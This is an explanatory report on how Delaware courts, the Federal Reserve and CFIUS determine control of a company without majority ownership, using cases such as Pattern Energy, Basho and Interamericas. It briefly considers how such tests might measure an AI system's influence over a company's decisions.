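# Legal tests for control without majority ownership, and their use for measuring AI influence

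## What control means when nobody holds a majority

In company law and regulation, control is the power to determine an organisation's important decisions. Whoever holds most of the votes in a company normally has that power. Many companies have no majority holder, so courts and regulators must work out whether an investor, lender, founder or supplier controls them anyway. The question comes up for banks, defence contractors, merging companies and foreign investments.

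Suppose a manufacturer buys a key component from a single supplier, which owns 3 percent of the manufacturer's shares and has no seat on its board. The managers call the supplier before they launch a product or talk to a possible buyer, and they drop the plan if the supplier objects. No document requires them to. Does the supplier control the manufacturer, or are the managers just being careful with a relationship they need to keep?

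A Delaware judge faced a less clear-cut version of this question in *In re Pattern Energy Group Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), which followed the sale of Pattern Energy, a wind and solar company. The judge had only the shareholders' allegations to go on. Riverstone, a private equity firm, had founded Pattern and later sold all its shares, but it still controlled the developer that supplied Pattern with new projects. Pattern's senior managers had worked with Riverstone for more than a decade, and a Riverstone partner sat on the board. Riverstone could also refuse consent if Pattern transferred its 29 percent stake in the developer through a merger. When Pattern came up for sale, a committee of independent directors acknowledged that one bidder, Brookfield, offered superior value, and then chose the bidder Riverstone preferred. The advisers knew how to structure a sale so that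 Riverstone's consent wasn't needed, but Brookfield came to believe that no deal could close without Riverstone, "even though it had no legal right to block a properly structured transaction".

Zurn let the case proceed but declined to decide whether Riverstone and its allies had controlled Pattern, because the answer depended on evidence nobody had yet gathered. The dispute ended in a $100 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nine-Figure Pattern Energy Buyout Suit Deal Approved in Delaware* (2024).

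### Why a majority normally settles the matter

An ordinary share carries a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect directors. The board of directors runs the company or oversees the officers, such as the chief executive, who run it day to day. Delaware law governs many large American corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause.

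A shareholder with 51 percent controls a company mostly through influence, backed by the right to remove directors. Laster (2025), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, points out that a majority shareholder has no direct authority over the company and can only elect and remove directors, adopt bylaws and veto certain large transactions. Directors who know that one holder can dismiss them tend to accommodate that holder. Control is possible below 51 percent because things other than the threat of dismissal can also make directors accommodating.

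### Routes to control without a majority

In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors*, a 2018 ruling, the Delaware Courts listed many sources of influence over a company and warned that no list could be complete. These are the main ones, each with an example:

- Votes, when the other holders are scattered. John D. Rockefeller Jr. owned 14.9 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana when he fought its chief executive for control in 1929, and he carried 59 percent of the outstanding votes.
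- Board seats. Alcatel, a large minority holder in Lynch Communication Systems, could name five of its eleven directors.
- Officers. Charles Guth held about 11 percent of Loft but was also its president and chairman, and a court found that he controlled it, a case Laster retells in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026).
- Information. Pattern's executives allegedly told the committee that Riverstone's consent rights were broad, when the advisers already knew a way round them.
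- Business dependence, meaning reliance on one party for revenue, supplies, finance or services. The internet company At Home could not operate profitably without the cooperation of its only significant customers, who were also shareholders.
- Vetoes. Georgetown, an investor in the technology company Basho, could block any new share issue, and Basho needed regular share issues to survive.
- Contracts. A bank that has lent heavily to a struggling company can dictate its policy as a condition of further credit.

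If one party holds a fraction b of the shares, and a fraction t of the other shares votes, that party can outvote everyone else, even if they unite, whenever b is greater than (1 − b) × t. A 20 percent block wins if fewer than a quarter of the other shares vote, and a 40 percent block wins if fewer than two-thirds do. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* shaped much of the later law, concluded from the Rockefeller contest that about 15 percent was the lowest stake with which a holder could keep control against a hostile management. One contest is weak evidence for a threshold, and Berle and Means gave some of the credit to Rockefeller's standing and the merits of his proposals. They used 20 percent as the threshold when they sorted the 200 largest American companies by who controlled them.

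Control over information is easy to underrate because it involves no formal power. A board can only choose among the options it hears about, so whoever prepares its reports can narrow the choice well before anyone votes. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts, so directors have little legal reason to redo the work behind those reports.

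Several of these routes need no shares at all. Berle and Means wrote that control could "conceivably" exist without any ownership interest, and gave the indebted company as one example. But the Delaware court in Basho observed that findings of control typically come from several sources combining on the particular facts of a case, rather than from one source alone.

### Influence, vetoes and unused power

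Influence is the power to affect an organisation's decisions without being able to determine them. Almost every large customer or lender has some. Parties exercise control and influence by the same means, so a list of a party's rights and relationships doesn't show which one the party has.

Vetoes are the hardest case, and Basho illustrates them best. Georgetown's head, Chester Davenport, vetoed one outside investment. He held up another until Basho agreed to borrow from Georgetown, put off a third investor, and strung a fourth along until it withdrew. Meanwhile, Georgetown delayed the loan payments it had promised. By January 2014, Basho's chairman doubted that the company could make its next payroll. Georgetown then offered a financing that would give it a majority of the votes and the right to appoint most of the directors. It gave the board less than twenty hours to decide, and the board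 accepted.

Before the deal, Davenport wrote that Georgetown had "negative control", and Georgetown told one would-be investor that it needed "total positive control". Negative control, the power to veto, is normally much weaker than positive control because it only preserves the status quo. But Basho was running out of money, so Georgetown could determine which deal the company took by blocking every other offer. After trial, the court found that Georgetown had controlled the decision. It said the veto alone would not have been enough, and it also relied on the misinformation Davenport had spread, his interference with managers and his threats. The same veto might have mattered little at a profitable company with its own cash.

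Some regulators sort vetoes by subject in advance. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk, uses the definition in *§ 800.208 Control* from the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Under that definition, the power to stop a company from selling all its assets does not in itself amount to control. But in one of the regulation's examples, a foreign investor with 9 percent of the shares has control because its vetoes cover important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives.

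Legal tests differ on whether unused power counts as control. The CFIUS definition covers the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised". Delaware judges have been stricter when a plaintiff claims that someone controlled a particular transaction, requiring proof of actual control rather than a potential ability to control. The difference makes sense because CFIUS tries to prevent future harm, while a court assigns responsibility for past harm.

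However, a test requiring proof that control was exercised can miss managers who guess what a powerful party wants and quietly drop whatever it would dislike. This leaves almost no evidence, whereas threats leave records such as emails. In the supplier puzzle, the most obedient manufacturer would be the one with no recorded objections from its supplier.

### Bright lines, weighing and presumptions

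A bright-line test is a rule based on one number, such as 25 percent of votes in US banking law. It is easy to apply, but an investor can avoid it by stopping at 24.9 percent. Congress relied on bright-line tests in its 1956 law on companies that own banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), Congress added another ground for finding control in 1970 because it was concerned that a company could keep its investment below the thresholds and still direct a bank's management.

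That addition was a multi-factor test, which weighs several kinds of relationship together. Such a test is harder to evade, because an investor gains nothing by giving up votes in exchange for vetoes and contracts, but its results are also harder to predict. Zurn cites an earlier Delaware judge who collected the cases on minority shareholders and found that a larger stake did not make a finding of control substantially more likely. That is what one would expect if the other facts mostly decided these cases, though to critics it looks arbitrary.

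The usual compromise is a rebuttable presumption, under which the regulator or court infers control from stated facts unless the party proves otherwise. Delaware's takeover statute, for instance, presumes that a holder of 20 percent or more of the voting stock has control unless the holder shows that it more likely than not lacks it. Investors know in advance what size of holding triggers the presumption, and those who really are passive can rebut it. A presumption alone doesn't cover parties who stay below the threshold, so the Federal Reserve, which relies heavily on presumptions, has kept the power to find control on the facts of a case.

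Delaware's judges have disagreed about how much predictability matters. In 2018 and 2024 the Court of Chancery treated Elon Musk as controlling Tesla without a majority, looking at more than his shares. Pollman and Will (2025), in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*, argue that control once required a majority, or a near-majority together with actual control of the business, and that courts then gradually began to find control at smaller stakes. Laster, who sits on the same court as Will, replies that weighing many factors is the older practice. In 1912 the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled a rival in which it held 37.5 percent of the shares, later 46 percent. The court also considered that Union Pacific's dominant figure had become the rival's president. Several courts that weighed many factors found no control after trial, so the approach did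 not always favour plaintiffs.

Laster has a stake in this because he wrote the Basho ruling, but the cases he collects make it hard to call the multi-factor approach new. Delaware's legislature rejected the approach in 2025. A holder without a majority or the right to choose most of the board now counts as a controlling stockholder only with at least a third of the voting power plus managerial authority. The state's supreme court upheld the change in February 2026, and Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the ruling as support for the effort to restore predictability.

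The new definition would apparently exclude the alleged control group in Pattern Energy, however closely the committee followed Riverstone's wishes. Riverstone held no shares by the time of the sale, and the group together held little more than 10 percent. Shareholders could still sue the directors, or accuse Riverstone of knowingly helping them breach their duties.

### What a finding of control leads to

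The Federal Reserve supervises companies that control American banks, with examinations, capital requirements and limits on their other business. A foreign investor that gains control of an American company may face a national security review, which can end in conditions or a prohibition. Under antitrust law as it stood in 1912, Union Pacific could not own a competing railroad. Under Delaware law, a controller owes duties of loyalty to the company and its other shareholders, and may have to show that a deal was fair to them. In securities law, control matters largely for disclosure to investors, and its definition sets no numerical threshold and extends to power held "by contract, or otherwise".

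These purposes largely explain the thresholds. Congress wanted banks to have financially sound owners and wanted commercial companies kept out of banking, so a federal appeals court could read the banking statute as requiring only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". Damages for a past transaction require firmer proof. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, the second part of Laster's (2026) study, finds a "definitional consensus" among statutes that use control for the same purposes as the law of fiduciary duty. The consensus is on method, which is to look at practical power from several sources. The numerical thresholds still differ, from 10 percent for public utility holding companies to a third in Delaware. Each reflects a judgement about how much power is too much for a given purpose, so they should not be read as competing measurements of one quantity.

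An AI system holds no shares, and it cannot sit on a Delaware board, because every director there must be a natural person. But it could still affect a company's decisions through information, if it drafts the options managers see, and through business dependence, if it does work the company can no longer do without it, perhaps without anyone noticing. Courts ask whether a lender or supplier merely affects an organisation's decisions or in practice determines them, and one can therefore ask the same about an AI system.

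## The Federal Reserve's test for controlling influence over banks

American banking law can treat one company as controlling another even when its influence falls well short of dictating what the other does. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which supervises the companies that own banks, spent half a century deciding case by case how much influence counted as control. In 2020 it adopted a rule that turned most of those standards into numerical thresholds. The rule is useful outside banking because it covers votes, board seats, contracts and business dependence in one scheme, and because the Board had to defend its choices against public objections.

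### What the statute covers

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank or another company if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of the target's voting securities, controls the election of most of the target's directors, or exercises a "controlling influence over the management or policies" of the target. Only companies, not individuals, can be controllers under the Act.

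The 25 percent and board-majority thresholds date from 1956, when the Act applied only to companies with two or more banks. In 1970 Congress extended it to owners of a single bank and added the controlling-influence clause to cover investors who stayed below both thresholds. The Board itself must make the finding of controlling influence, after giving notice and the chance of a hearing. The Act presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of the votes does not control the target. Between 5 and 25 percent, whether a company has control depends on the facts of the case.

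The Board has long held that an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to determine the outcome of any significant matter. It relies on a 1941 case about public utility holding companies, in which a federal appeals court said that those with a controlling influence need not "be able to carry their point". Banking law therefore treats as control some of what would count only as influence elsewhere.

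In a 2008 policy statement, the Federal Reserve described the Act as a kind of bargain. A company that controls a bank may profit from managing it well, but must also be ready to support it with more money and management. An investor who could steer a bank without legally counting as a controller would get the benefits without the obligations.

### Patagonia and Interamericas

In the Ninth Circuit's *Patagonia Corporation v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1975), the company claimed that it had control and the regulator denied it, the reverse of the usual dispute.

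Patagonia, an Arizona company that owned one bank, held 20.005 percent of Pima Savings and Loan Association on June 30, 1968, and had placed three people on Pima's fifteen-member board. It later bought the rest of the shares. The 1970 amendments barred bank owners from most other businesses, and the Federal Reserve Board counted savings and loans among the barred businesses. But a company could keep any business it had been engaged in, directly or through a subsidiary, on June 30, 1968. If Patagonia had a controlling influence over Pima by then, Pima was its subsidiary and Patagonia could keep all of it. Otherwise Patagonia could keep only the original 20.005 percent.

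Patagonia submitted affidavits from its three directors on Pima's board and from three other Pima directors. It said its representatives could persuade the rest of Pima's board, and that its plan to buy the remaining shares was well known and apparently unopposed. The Federal Reserve Board replied that some of the other directors had prestige and influence too, that Patagonia's directors had not served long, and that the other shareholders had formed a voting trust to resist the purchase. The court held that controlling influence was a question of fact about two particular companies and, without choosing between these accounts, sent the case back for a hearing with live witnesses. In its *Determination made that Patagonia Corporation is not indefinitely grandfathered* (1977), the Federal Reserve Board refused Patagonia an indefinite right to keep Pima.

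This reversal of roles is a reason for caution about testimony on influence. Patagonia's witnesses knew that a finding of control would help the company. In an ordinary case, they would have had good reason to describe the same board meetings as proof that Patagonia had little say.

In the Fifth Circuit case *Interamericas Investments, Ltd. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1997), the investors hid their control instead. In 1985 a group of mostly Mexican investors set out to buy the National Bank of Conroe, a small bank in Texas. A local lawyer, Robert Rice, had told their organiser, Peter Ulrich, that the Board would not approve foreign control. So the group formed a Cayman Islands company, Interamericas, and recruited residents of Conroe to hold the bank's shares in their own names. A Houston bank lent the residents the money, and the investors secured the loans in full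 with certificates of deposit. Apart from Rice and four others, the residents paid nothing. The residents signed a ten-year irrevocable voting trust that let Rice vote their shares. Together, Rice and the residents held about 80 percent of the bank.

Rice's filings with regulators left out the foreign investors. When he set up a holding company for the bank, he did not disclose that it would issue 95 percent of its equity to Interamericas as non-voting shares. In 1988, Rice and Ulrich fell out, and Ulrich applied to take over Rice's voting shares. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas investigated and found out who had funded the purchase of the bank. The Board later fined Interamericas $1 million and Ulrich $10,000. Interamericas had made $6.6 million on the sale of the bank.

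In court, the two men argued that they had lacked control after 1988, because Rice's shares were in escrow and the escrow agreement said neither man could vote them until the Board approved the transfer. The judges rejected this argument because Rice could act with Ulrich's approval, Ulrich could waive the condition about Board approval on his own, and together they could do whatever neither could do alone. The court wrote that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" may trigger the Act. The men's quarrel made no difference, since the statute refers to the power to vote and not to the likelihood of using it.

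In 2020 the Board quoted that phrase to explain what a controlling influence requires, but the case doesn't support that use. The judges were applying the 25 percent threshold, and they expressly declined to consider the controlling-influence clause because they didn't need it.

This difference affects whether unused power counts as control. A company can have the power to vote shares without using it. But Congress wrote that a company controls a bank if it "exercises" a controlling influence, which sounds like something the company actually does. In the same year, Congress defined a subsidiary as a company over which a holding company "has the power" to exercise such an influence. The Board's 2020 procedure uses the power wording for both banks and other companies. Some commenters on the rule argued that Congress had meant to cover only "actual control", and the word "exercises" gives their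 argument some support. The 1941 case and decades of practice support the Board's reading.

### Why the Board wrote a rule

After 1970 the Board issued a few presumptions about control in 1971 and 1984, and policy statements in 1982 and 2008. Beyond these, an investor had to know how the Board and its staff had treated similar deals. Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, said that only people with "a long apprenticeship" understood the subject of control, a remark repeated in the National Law Review's *Will Recent Clarification of Control in Regulation Y Translate to Regulation W?*.

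The uncertainty most affected large minority investors, who often want several protections at once, such as a board seat, a few vetoes and perhaps a commercial agreement. Each might be harmless alone, but it was hard to predict when the combination would count as control. To address this, the Board typically asked for passivity commitments, which are written promises not to try to control the bank.

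The Board proposed a rule in May 2019 and adopted the final version in January 2020. It later postponed the effective date from April 1 to September 30, 2020. The Board said most of the rule restated its existing practice and expected no major impact on the industry, but the rule did loosen some limits. Previously, an investor with more than 10 percent of the votes could often have only one or two directors, however many directors the bank had. The Board had also objected when such an investor sought other shareholders' votes on any issue, or threatened to sell its stake unless the bank changed course. The 2020 rule contains no presumption against either action, and the Board stopped asking for the standard passivity commitments in ordinary cases.

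### The presumptions by share of votes

The rule sorts investors into tiers by their share of the votes and lists, for each tier, the relationships that lead the Board to presume control. The table gives the presumptions as the Board adopted them in 2020. "Investor" and "target" both include subsidiaries.

| Relationship | 5% to under 10% of votes | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
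| Directors who represent the investor | 25% or more of the board | 25% or more of the board | 25% or more of the board |
| Blocking or deciding power on the board | Investor's directors can make or block major decisions | Same | Same |
| Committees that can bind the target | No presumption | Investor's directors fill more than 25% of the seats | Same |
| Board chair | No presumption | No presumption | Investor's director is chair |
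| Chief executive | Investor's employee or director holds the post | Same | Same |
| Senior managers who also work for the investor or sit on its board | Two or more | Two or more | One or more |
| Proxy contest | No presumption | Investor proposes rival nominees who would bring it to 25% or more of the board | Same |
| Limiting contractual rights | Any | Any | Any |
| Business on non-market terms | No presumption | Any | Any |
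| Business as a share of the target's annual revenues or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) explains that one relationship over its limit is enough to trigger a presumption of control. The presumptions set a separate limit for each relationship at each tier, and they don't add up relationships that fall just short. An investor could hold 14.9 percent of the votes, fill three of thirteen board seats, lend the target one senior manager and supply 4.9 percent of its expenses without triggering any presumption in the table. The Board could still find control by considering all the circumstances.

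A director counts as the investor's representative if he or she serves the investor's interests on the target's board. Such directors typically include the investor's officers, employees and directors, people who held such posts within the past two years, and people the investor nominated. A nonvoting observer at board meetings does not count. A senior manager is anyone who takes part in major policymaking, whatever the job title. The Federal Reserve admitted that this definition "is not precise" and said it might clarify it with experience.

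A limiting contractual right is a contract term that lets the investor significantly restrict the target's discretion over operational and policy decisions. The rule's examples include power over new lines of business, mergers, large expenditures, dividends, the pay and dismissal of senior managers, and the choice of auditor. A requirement that the target keep a financial ratio within limits also qualifies. Such terms are common in loan agreements, and they don't trigger this presumption if the lender holds no shares. If the lender also holds 5 percent of the votes, a single such term triggers it. The rule exempts terms that keep a target running normally while a merger is pending.

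The Board seems more worried about an investor's power over decisions than about its access to information or to the people who make those decisions. The examples of harmless contract terms include rights to the reports that ordinary shareholders get, to notice of important events, and to regular consultation. With these terms and the treatment of observers, an investor can learn a great deal and give its views without approaching any threshold.

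### How to count the votes

An investor's voting percentage in a class of shares is the larger of the fraction of the shares it holds and the fraction of the votes it holds. This stops investors from escaping the rule through shares with unusual voting power.

The Board generally treats options to buy shares as if the investor had already exercised them. Suppose an investor holds 8 of a company's 100 voting shares and has an option on 10 new ones. The Board counts this investor's option and normally ignores those held by others, which gives (8 + 10) / (100 + 10), or about 16.4 percent. This puts the investor in the top tier, even though it holds only 8 percent of the actual votes. Some commenters asked the Board to ignore options that would lose money if exercised. The Board refused because a rise in the share price could then suddenly make an investor a controller, with no chance to seek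 approval first.

If a company itself holds 5 percent or more of a target's shares, the Board normally also counts the target shares held by the company's directors, senior managers and controlling shareholders, and by their immediate families.

### A worked example

Suppose a payments company owns 9 percent of a bank's voting shares and provides the bank with services worth $6 million a year. At that level of ownership, the limit on business between them is 10 percent of revenues or expenses. The bank's annual expenses are $100 million, so the services account for 6 percent and are within the limit. If no other relationship exceeds the Board's limits, the Board presumes that the company does not control the bank.

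The company then buys another 3 percent of the shares. At 12 percent of the votes, the limit on business falls to 5 percent, so its $6 million in services now triggers a presumption of control, even though the contract and the people at both companies haven't changed. The company could have avoided the presumption by keeping its stake below 10 percent or cutting its services to less than $5 million. With 16 percent of the votes, it would have had to keep its services below $2 million.

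An investor can also exceed the limit without changing its own dealings with the bank. Suppose the 12 percent holder supplies services worth $4.8 million to a bank with expenses of $100 million, which is within the limit. If the bank cuts its expenses to $90 million, the same services make up 5.3 percent of the total and exceed the limit. Commenters asked for a grace period in such cases. The Board declined, reasoning that annual figures already smooth out enough of the variation.

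### Presumptions outside the tiers

The Board presumes control in some cases regardless of the table. The simplest is when an investor owns one third or more of the target's total equity, which includes non-voting shares. If a target has $70 million of common equity and $30 million of non-voting preferred equity, an investor with 10 percent of the common shares and 90 percent of the preferred has $7 million plus $27 million, or 34 percent of the total. The Board therefore presumes control, even though the investor has only a tenth of the votes. The Board may also treat debt as equity if it works like equity, for instance because it has an extremely distant repayment date and ranks behind other debts.

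The Board's explanation for this presumption describes influence that doesn't depend on votes. Managers are likely to listen to a large shareholder because they want stable capital, may need to raise more, and fear that the market would take the sale of a large block as a bad sign.

The Board can presume that a company controls another without owning any of its shares. It does so if the company, under any "agreement, understanding, or management contract", directs the other company's general management or core decisions, or exercises significant influence over them. The standard example is serving as a general partner or trustee. The Board also presumes that a company advising an investment fund controls the fund if the adviser has 5 percent of the votes or 25 percent of the total equity, except during the first year of a fund that the adviser set up. Control is also presumed if a company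 consolidates another in its accounts under US accounting rules, which can happen through contracts alone.

Former controllers face a stricter standard. If a company held at least 25 percent of the votes or controlled the election of most directors at any time in the past two years, the Board presumes that its control continues as long as it keeps 15 percent of any class. The presumption does not apply if an unaffiliated holder has half or more of every class. The Board cited a 1943 utilities case in which the court said that long-standing influences "are not severed instantaneously, sharply and completely".

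The Board presumes that an investor does not control a bank if the investor holds less than 10 percent of every class of voting securities and triggers none of the presumptions of control. Neither kind of presumption applies to an investor with 18 percent and no other ties to the bank, though the Board said it generally does not expect to find control unless a presumption of control applies.

The supplier from the start of the report owns 3 percent of its customer's shares, and the customer's managers call it before every big decision. If the customer were a bank, the supplier would probably not count as controlling it. No tier applies below 5 percent, however much business the two do together. The best argument for finding control would be that the managers' habit of calling amounts to an "understanding" that gives the supplier significant influence over core decisions. That reading is a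 stretch, since the rule's examples are all formal roles, but the word is broad enough to allow it.

### From preliminary determination to hearing

If the Board concludes that an investor such as the payments company has the power to exercise a controlling influence, it can issue a preliminary determination with a statement of the facts. The company then has 30 days to respond, unless the Board allows more. It can submit a plan to end the relationship promptly, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the finding. A company that doesn't respond gives up its right to present more information or ask for a hearing.

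A company that contests the finding submits written evidence. This may include a description of all its current and planned relationships with the target, copies of the agreements, and an explanation of why the relationships don't amount to control. The company may submit any relevant information, including facts that the presumptions don't take into account. For example, the payments company might show that the bank could change suppliers within weeks, or that another shareholder holds most of the votes.

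The Board must hold a hearing or similar proceeding if the company asks for one and material facts are in dispute. In that proceeding, the presumptions apply under the federal rules of evidence. The Board then issues a final order. If it finds a controlling influence, it can require the company to either end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it.

Much of the work happens earlier, when companies consult the Board's staff. In its explanation of the rule, the Board repeatedly invites companies with doubtful cases to do so. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) noted that the rule left significant room for such consultation, along with various questions of interpretation. White & Case's *Federal Reserve finalizes rule updating controlling influence framework* (2020) said that the rule improved on the old framework, but that its success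 would depend on how far the staff followed it in practice. Both firms advise investors, who benefit from certainty, but the concern is fair because the Board can still find control without a presumption, so the table cannot be a complete guide.

### Objections to the thresholds

Many commenters thought the proposed thresholds were too low and warned that they would discourage investment in banks and stop banks from investing in young technology companies. Others feared that the rule would weaken the existing framework, allow companies to gain more influence over banks without supervision, or concentrate bank ownership in fewer hands.

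The business limits drew some of the most specific criticism. One proposed alternative would have presumed control only at 50 percent of revenues and expenses for investors with 5 to 10 percent of the votes, at 33 percent for those with 10 to 15 percent, and at 25 percent above that. The Board kept its own figures of 10, 5 and 2 percent, calling them reasonable and "generally consistent with its past practice". Consistency with past practice doesn't show that a supplier gains real leverage over a bank at 5 percent of expenses but not at 4 percent, so the figures are better read as administrative cut-offs than as measurements of influence.

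Several commenters argued that the Board was confusing influence over a contract with influence over management. A supplier that accounts for 6 percent of a bank's spending may be able to negotiate a better price, but that doesn't mean it has any say in whom the bank hires or lends to. The Board answered that a large business relationship can give one company strong influence over the other, and that it had long treated such relationships this way.

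That answer is rather weak, but the design of the rule partly makes up for it. A business relationship alone never triggers one of these presumptions, because the investor must also hold at least 5 percent of the votes. A supplier with both can raise a matter as a shareholder and remind the bank of what it could lose as a customer. The objection still mostly holds where the bank could easily buy the same service elsewhere.

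A few commenters wanted to drop the numerical thresholds and presume control only when a company tries to influence management by threatening to end or change a business relationship. The Board said such threats could be relevant in a particular case but declined to add a presumption about them because it would make the rule more complex. A better argument for keeping the thresholds is that a rule based on threats would miss cases where managers give way before any threat is made.

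The commenters did win a substantial change. The proposal had counted business that was large for either company, but the final rule measures it only against the target's revenues and expenses. The Board accepted that an investor who depends heavily on a bank has a reason to influence it, but not necessarily the means. If a small software firm earns half its revenue from a large bank, and its fees are 0.1 percent of the bank's expenses, losing the relationship would hurt the software firm much more than the bank.

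Some commenters wanted to go further and leave out expenses. They argued that a supplier gains no extra control over a company by being a large expense for it, except in uncommon cases, such as when the supplier's service is hard to replace. The Board kept expenses in the test and said in a footnote that it might raise concerns about business below the thresholds in special cases, for example where relationships are "difficult to replace and are necessary for core functions".

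This footnote may matter more for software, including AI systems, than anything in the table. The thresholds are based on what a service costs, but a bank might spend only a fraction of 1 percent of its budget on a system it needs to process payments or assess loans. The Board gave no method for judging how hard a service is to replace. Any finding of control would concern the company that supplies the system, since only companies can be controllers.

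### Objections to the definitions

Commenters also complained that the list of limiting contractual rights included standard investor protections and ordinary loan terms. They said that if one part of a financial group held shares in a company, another part might be unable to lend to it. The Board replied that a term that significantly restricts a company's discretion does so whether or not it is standard in the market. This reply seems to describe power correctly, but it doesn't address the complaint that useful loans would become harder to make.

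The Board cited complexity in refusing many other exceptions, including separate standards for public companies and exclusions for ordinary arm's-length business. Its refusal to adjust the test for how the other shares are held had the greatest drawback. An investor with 12 percent faces the same presumptions whether the other shares are widely scattered or one rival owns 60 percent, although it would plainly have more voting power in the first case.

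The Board conceded that a large investor's influence may depend on who else owns shares. But it noted that the statute allows several companies to control the same target at once, even when one of them has a majority. It also worried that an investor could become a presumptive controller only because other people had bought or sold shares. That worry is reasonable, but the business limits have the same defect, as the example of the bank that cut its spending shows.

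Finally, some commenters wanted one definition of control for all the Board's rules. Others said the rules serve different purposes, and the Board agreed. It applied the new presumptions to bank holding companies and, with small differences, to the owners of savings and loan associations. It did not change other banking rules, so index funds still face several tests at once.

### Index funds and three separate tests

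An index fund buys the shares on a published list and holds them while they stay on it. Companies that manage many such funds have grown large enough to own more than 10 percent of many banks. They rarely want to run a bank, but owning its shares can subject them to three separate legal tests.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a group found to control a bank comes under lasting supervision. The Change in Bank Control Act requires a one-time notice from anyone about to acquire control, which its regulations presume at 10 percent. Regulation O, which limits what a bank may lend to its insiders, treats anyone with more than 10 percent of a class of voting shares as a principal shareholder and therefore as an insider. Federal Reserve staff explained in a 2026 memo that the Board generally adds together the holdings of all the funds in a group for this purpose.

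Passivity commitments address the first two tests. The Board stopped asking most investors for them in 2020 but continued to obtain them from mutual fund groups. The Federal Reserve said in December 2025 that groups covered by the relevant agency correspondence can acquire up to 15 percent of a bank, or in some cases 20 percent or more, without filing under either Act.

These commitments restrict what a fund group does, but they cannot remove the influence that comes from size. In explaining its treatment of total equity, the Board itself says that managers tend to heed large shareholders whether or not those shareholders vote. An index fund probably has less of this influence, because it holds a bank's shares only because they are in the index and so cannot easily threaten to sell them. The bank's managers may still care what a 15 percent holder thinks.

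Regulation O causes a different problem by restricting a bank's loans to an insider's "related interests", meaning companies that the insider controls. It presumes control at levels that large fund groups often reach. Suppose a group owns 11 percent of a bank and also has a large stake in a manufacturer. An ordinary loan from the bank to the manufacturer can then count as a loan to an insider, even if the fund group had no part in the loan. This problem has little to do with whether the group influences the bank. According to Simpson Thacher's *Federal Reserve Proposes Long Awaited Modernization of Regulation O Insider Lending Rules* (2026), the Board estimated that up to 2,047 companies might be caught this way.

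Regulators have granted temporary relief since 2019. Under the December 2025 version, a group's funds other than index funds may not together own more than 10 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, and the group may not have or seek a representative on the bank's board. The Federal Reserve's *SR 25-6* (2025) extends the relief until January 1, 2027, or until a revised Regulation O takes effect, whichever comes first.

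In July 2026 the Board proposed a permanent solution as part of what Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) called the first comprehensive update of Regulation O since 1979. Under the proposal, the Board would no longer presume that a "qualified fund complex" controls the companies in its portfolio. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve proposes comprehensive modernization of Regulation O* explains that the Board took this indirect approach because it cannot change the 10 percent threshold for principal shareholders, which Congress set in statute. A qualifying group with 11 percent of a bank would therefore remain an insider, but the bank could lend to the manufacturer without applying the insider limits. The exemption would apply only to Regulation O, so it would not settle whether the same group has a controlling influence under the Bank Holding Company Act. The Federal Reserve (2026) extended the comment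 period to November 4, less than two months before the temporary relief was due to expire.

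## How CFIUS reviews minority foreign investments

CFIUS applies two tests to decide which foreign investments it can review for national security risks. The first covers deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress added the second in 2018 to cover investors who lack control but gain inside access to a sensitive business or a say in its decisions. A foreign investor that buys 4 percent of an American company, along with the right to observe its board meetings, may therefore have to submit the deal for review, even though banking law would presume that an investor with 4 percent of a bank's votes did not control it.

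An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members are two White House offices and the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says it considers only a deal's effects on national security.

Most filings are voluntary. The parties can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of up to 45 more. CFIUS can clear the deal, agree on conditions with the parties or impose them, or refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it or order the investor to sell. Parties often file for their own protection, because CFIUS can open a case on an unreported deal, even after completion, but normally can't reopen one it has cleared unless the parties misled it or seriously broke an agreement.

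Both tests determine only whether CFIUS may review a deal. CFIUS decides separately whether the deal endangers national security, and it clears many deals that plainly give the investor control. Under banking law, by contrast, a finding of control itself creates obligations.

### Power over important matters

CFIUS defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the investor ever uses it. The investor may hold this power through a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, proxies, a special share, contracts, or formal or informal arrangements to act with others. The definition also covers "other means" and sets no percentage threshold.

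The current text on the eCFR names ten kinds of important matters:

- selling, leasing, mortgaging or otherwise transferring any of the principal assets
- reorganising, merging or dissolving the business
- closing, moving or substantially altering production, operational or research facilities
- major spending, issues of shares or debt, dividends, and the operating budget
- choosing new lines of business
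- entering, ending or not fulfilling significant contracts
- policies on the treatment of non-public technical, financial or other proprietary information
- appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers, or the general partner of a partnership
- appointing or dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology or classified government information
- amending the company's founding documents on any of these matters

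Other "similarly important" matters also count. Much of the list would fit any law about control, and the list overlaps heavily with the contract terms that trigger the Federal Reserve's presumptions of control. The items on proprietary information and on employees with sensitive access reflect the national security purpose, since a bank regulator would have little reason to ask who can dismiss those employees.

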